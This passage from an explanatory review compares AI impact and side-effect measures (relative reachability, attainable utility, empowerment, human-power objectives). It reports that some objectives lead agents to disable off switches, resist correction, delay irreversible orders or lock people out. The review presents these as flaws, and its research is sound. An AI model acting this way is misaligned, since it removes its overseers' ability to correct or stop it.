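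The repaired future-task reward is therefore safe around other people because of truncation. Truncation is based on the reasonable requirement that the agent shouldn't interfere. But this requirement overrides the objective that uncertainty about later goals produces, so it can't follow from that objective.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they "have not derived any existing approaches" as solutions to the game, and that the choice of baseline and of summary function "remains more of an art than a science". They encourage other researchers to find conditions under which attainable utility preservation would solve the game. Any such conditions would have to reverse the sign of the term for attainable value, and no choice of prior can do that while the other rules of the game stay the same.

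Turner and colleagues warn that an agent maximising its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or might move too far away for people to reach it easily. Neither can happen in their model, where the announcement always arrives.

Letting the assistant block the announcement wouldn't be enough to justify the absolute penalty, because the assistant would have no reason to block it. In the hallway, learning the goal immediately is worth 0.9 and never learning it is worth 0.54. More generally, choosing a policy after hearing the goal is at least as good on average as choosing one before. By contrast, an objective that rewards options can favour disabling an off switch, as in the earlier example with four rooms. To derive a penalty on gains, a model would need to include people who sometimes have good reason to use that switch, for instance because the assistant's prior leaves out their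 actual goal.

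## Which options count, and whose

The sum of best values runs over a list of later goals. Neither derivation determines which goals belong on the list or how much each should count, and the idea of preserving options doesn't either. Almost every action closes some options. As Turner and colleagues point out, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly. A useful measure therefore has to treat some losses as larger than others.

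In the value-difference form, the weights w_x determine how much each option counts. Relative reachability weights all states equally, but this is not neutral, because the weights depend on the number of states and therefore on how finely the designer describes the environment.

### How a finer description changes the weights

Here is an example that isn't from any of the papers. A room contains a vase and a lamp, each either intact or broken, so there are four states. An agent that breaks one object can no longer reach two of the four states. With undiscounted reachability, the relative reachability penalty for breaking either object is 1/2.

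Now suppose that the agent can turn the intact vase and that the designer also records which of nine directions it faces. The vase then has ten conditions, nine intact and one broken, so the room has 20 states. Breaking the vase makes 18 of them unreachable, and the penalty rises to 0.9. If the designer instead records nine arrangements of the shards, which the agent can sweep from one to another, there are again 20 states. But breaking the vase now makes only the two states with an intact vase unreachable, and the penalty falls to 0.1.

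The table also gives the attainable utility distance, calculated as for the room with two vases, with an independent random reward for each state.

| What the designer records | Relative reachability, vase broken | Relative reachability, lamp broken | Attainable utility distance, vase broken | Attainable utility distance, lamp broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only intact or broken | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
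| Also the direction of the intact vase | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.043 |
| Also the arrangement of the shards | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.043 |

Suppose the agent has to knock over either the vase or the lamp to get past. If the designer records only whether they are intact, the agent has no preference. It breaks the lamp if the designer records which way the vase faces, and the vase if the designer records the vase's shards, even though the room is the same in each case. Using a small sample of random reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because on average the sample gives the same figures as the whole population.

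Heitzig and Potham (2026) warn in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that their own measure can have the same distortion when some goals have many more variations than others. They add that someone could exploit this.

SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, suggests that a designer can't avoid the choice by recording everything. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0*, note that reachability measures become particularly difficult to use when chance plays a part, because nearly every state the agent visits is unique. Even a careful agent can hardly ever return to exactly the same state, so the designer has to group similar states together, and the grouping determines the weights.

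Grouping states by physical size doesn't work either. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that measures its impact by what happens to large objects such as planets. Its actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which changes the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would count as trivial by comparison. The example is about physical change, but an option-based measure would fail in the same way if most of its goals concerned orbits. Naiff and Goel conclude that nobody can measure impact without specifying what is relevant to people.

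### Why the measures don't count options

Empowerment comes close to counting the options that remain without weighting them. It is the highest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state, or roughly the number of different futures the agent can reliably choose between, measured in bits. In a deterministic environment, an agent that can choose among four states has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

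Suppose an environment has six states, A to F. By default the agent could reach A, B, C and D, but after some action it can reach C, D, E and F instead. Its empowerment is 2 bits in both cases, so a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. Undiscounted relative reachability penalizes the loss of A and B by 2/6. If it also counted the gain of E and F, the penalty would be 4/6.

A count without weights treats every option as equally valuable. A penalty on lost empowerment could therefore miss the loss of the sushi if the agent replaced it with a vase, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

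A count of options still depends on how the designer describes the room. In the room with the vase and the lamp, an agent with enough time to reach any state has an empowerment of 2 bits if the designer records only what is broken, and about 4.3 bits under either of the finer descriptions. Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions.

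Researchers disagree on whether an agent should have more empowerment or less. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, reasoning that an agent with more control over its environment tends to have larger side effects. Krakovna and colleagues note that maximising it would discourage irreversible damage but also encourage interference.

### Evidence from random goals

If the ability to pursue one goal correlates with the ability to pursue most others, the choice of weights may hardly matter in practice. The best-known evidence is that five random reward functions were enough in the 2019 gridworlds.

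Those worlds had only dozens of states, and their designers had left out nearly everything irrelevant, so each contained little besides the agent and the object it might damage. The experiment therefore shows that a small sample of reward functions can stand in for a large population when the description is good. It doesn't test bad descriptions, such as that of the vase in the example above.

In SafeLife, a harder test, Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing where the green cells end up with and without the agent. They sample 1,000 states from each case, average them, and calculate how far cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other. They insist that designers not train agents on this score, or on any penalty specific to one colour of cell, because an agent that learned to spare green cells would not have learned to avoid side effects in general.

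In the 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues trained most agents for five million steps on sets of eight randomly generated levels. The attainable utility agent spent about a million of these steps learning action values for its single auxiliary reward. It then learned the task while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers tuned the settings on only one of the four tasks.

The table compares the two kinds of auxiliary reward tested, the learned compression of the agent's observations and the random projection. It gives side effects as a share of those caused by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

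| Task | Learned compression | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Similar to another algorithm with no penalty |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Slightly more than 63% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About 100% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

Both rewards reduced side effects on the last task, although neither was chosen to protect green cells. This supports the idea that many goals depend on the same things. But the learned reward did better on every task, so the choice of goal also mattered.

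Turner and colleagues also varied the settings on the first task. They tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards, and compressed observations into anywhere from 1 to 64 numbers. Even the worst version caused fewer side effects than an agent without a penalty, which is the strongest evidence here that the details matter little. Other results are harder to interpret. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects without hurting task performance, but the SafeLife results with four and eight rewards surprised the researchers, who did not explain them. Compressing observations into more numbers usually led to more side effects, probably because the rewards were harder to learn.

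Later results are also mixed. In the 2022 comparison based on the delayed specification game, preserving random goals helped with most new goals in Options but not in Damage. In the 2025 study of the boy and the water vat, the random goals gave the agent a reason to preserve the vat, but none was about what the person inside could still do.

### The agent's options and other people's

In all three measures, the value V(s) is the best that the agent itself could do from state s. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical*, meaning they depend on whose abilities one measures. Heitzig and Potham likewise describe relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as measuring lost options "from the agent's perspective".

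The reasons for wanting such a measure are usually about people. On Turner's account of impact in *Reframing Impact*, for example, a broken vase is a side effect because its owner can't easily repair it.

An action that removes the agent's options often removes people's options too. If a robot breaks a vase, for example, nobody can use it. The effects can differ when the robot and the people have different abilities. Suppose a household robot locks the kitchen with a code that only it knows. The residents can't get in without the robot, but the robot can still reach every state it could reach before, including those in which a resident is in the kitchen, because it can unlock the door. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is therefore zero, and discounting adds only a small penalty for the extra step.

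Conversely, a robot that breaks its own gripper loses most of its options and receives a large penalty, though the residents may have lost little except its help. More generally, limits on an agent's own abilities do not necessarily limit what happens in the world.

### Valuing what others can still achieve

An obvious remedy is to put other people's values into the formula. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this for an agent that finishes its task before others use the same environment. At each step it receives its own task reward, r, multiplied by α₁. At the last step it receives

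α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where s′ is the final state and the sum runs over value functions V that others may have. P(V) is the probability of each. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls *caring coefficients*, set how much the agent cares about itself and about others. A value function can belong to someone with different abilities from the agent's, and that person doesn't have to act optimally.

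The experiments use a gridworld in which agents build boxes. Each agent needs wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, and there is only one key. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key, so the next agent couldn't build anything. When α₂ was slightly above zero, the first agent put the key back on its way out. At higher values, it also gave up 12 points to carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory, and it left the key near the door that the next agent would use. Some of this help lost the first agent at least as many points as it saved the second.

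In another version, both agents work at the same time, and the second follows a fixed plan. With α₁ set to 1, the rewards were as follows.

| α₂ | Considerate agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so very little concern for the other agent is enough to make it return the key. When α₂ is above 1, the considerate agent lets the other agent use the key first, which only moves 8 points from itself to the other agent.

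The formula above rewards the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. To reward only avoiding harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This equals V(s₀) minus a penalty for losses only, by the identity that links relative reachability to the future-task reward. The losses-only formula therefore works just as well for other people's abilities as for the agent's, but it still needs a baseline, which here is s₀.

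A measure that preserves other people's options also needs a rule for combining their interests. In one example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the next person. If the agent maximises the average value for the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it considers only the worst case, it leaves the doll as close as possible to whoever is furthest away. If it uses the losses-only rule, it puts the doll back where it found it, because leaving it anywhere else would make one of the others worse off.

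Protecting one person's interests can also limit someone else's options. In another example, the shortest way to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. An agent that gives the owner no weight crosses the garden, and one that gives the owner a weight of 1 walks around. At a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route as well.

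Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved how to obtain a realistic distribution over other people's value functions. They suggest using observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that an agent with the wrong distribution may do harm while its designers believe it is helping. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, and there may be no good way to choose coefficients that make them comparable.

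### Human power as an objective

Probabilities avoid part of the scale problem because they run from 0 to 1 for everyone. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a goal as a set of states that a person might want to reach. A person's power is then

W = log₂ Σ V_g^ζ

where the sum runs over possible goals and V_g is the probability that the person achieves goal g. The robot estimates V_g from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. It doesn't try to find out which goal a person actually has.

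A person who can choose with certainty between two goals has a power of 1 bit. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, gives more weight to reliable options. For example, if a person can only choose between two coin tosses, each of four goals is achievable with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the person's power is 0 bits.

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham give the robot a reward of

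−(Σ 2^(−W))^η

where the sum runs over people and η, which is slightly above 1, discourages the robot from trading power now against power later. Two people with 1 bit each have a sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot took away one person's last choice, that person's term alone would be 1. However much power the other person gained, the sum would stay above 1, so the robot's reward would be lower than before.

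Heitzig and Potham tested this objective in a small gridworld in which a locked door separates a person from a goal square. The robot has no information about the goal and treats every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The robot clearly succeeded, but in this gridworld opening a door lets the person reach more squares and harms nobody. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large environments where safety is critical.

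The objective doesn't always favour more options, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If β measures how reliably a person picks the best option, the robot should offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With β and ζ both at 2, that is about six. This violates Kreps's first axiom, under which a larger menu is never worse. Kreps could adopt that axiom because he assumed that people always choose the best item for the taste they turn out to have.

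The objective also rewards increasing people's power, not just preserving it. The robot may therefore delay an order with irreversible effects, because carrying it out ends the person's chance to change their mind, though Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually. They also expect that in most cases the robot would disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. A version closer to preserving options would allow the robot only actions that aren't expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. They mention this version but analyse only the robot that tries to increase power.

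Measuring people's power still requires weights over goals. The 2026 paper derives the power formula, except for the value of ζ, from axioms. One axiom, neutrality, requires that power depend only on how achievable the listed goals are, not on what they are. Every listed goal therefore has the same weight, so the measured power depends on how the designer divides goals up.

Suppose a person can reach the kitchen and the garden with certainty. If each place counts as one goal, the person's power is 1 bit, and losing access to either place reduces it to zero. If the designer instead lists nine spots in the garden as separate goals, there are ten goals and the person's power is 3.3 bits. Losing the kitchen then reduces it by only 0.15 bits, while losing the garden removes all 3.3. A robot that could keep only one door open would choose the garden door, even for someone who wanted to cook.

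Heitzig and Potham consider making every state a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list of goals. But their 2025 paper rejected single-state goals, partly because such goals work badly when someone refines the model of the world. In the 2026 paper, they also suggest replacing the equal weights with a probability distribution over a person's goals, which the system would update as it learned about them. A system that learned slowly would mostly keep people's options open, while one that learned quickly would behave more like an ordinary assistant that tries to work out what a person wants.
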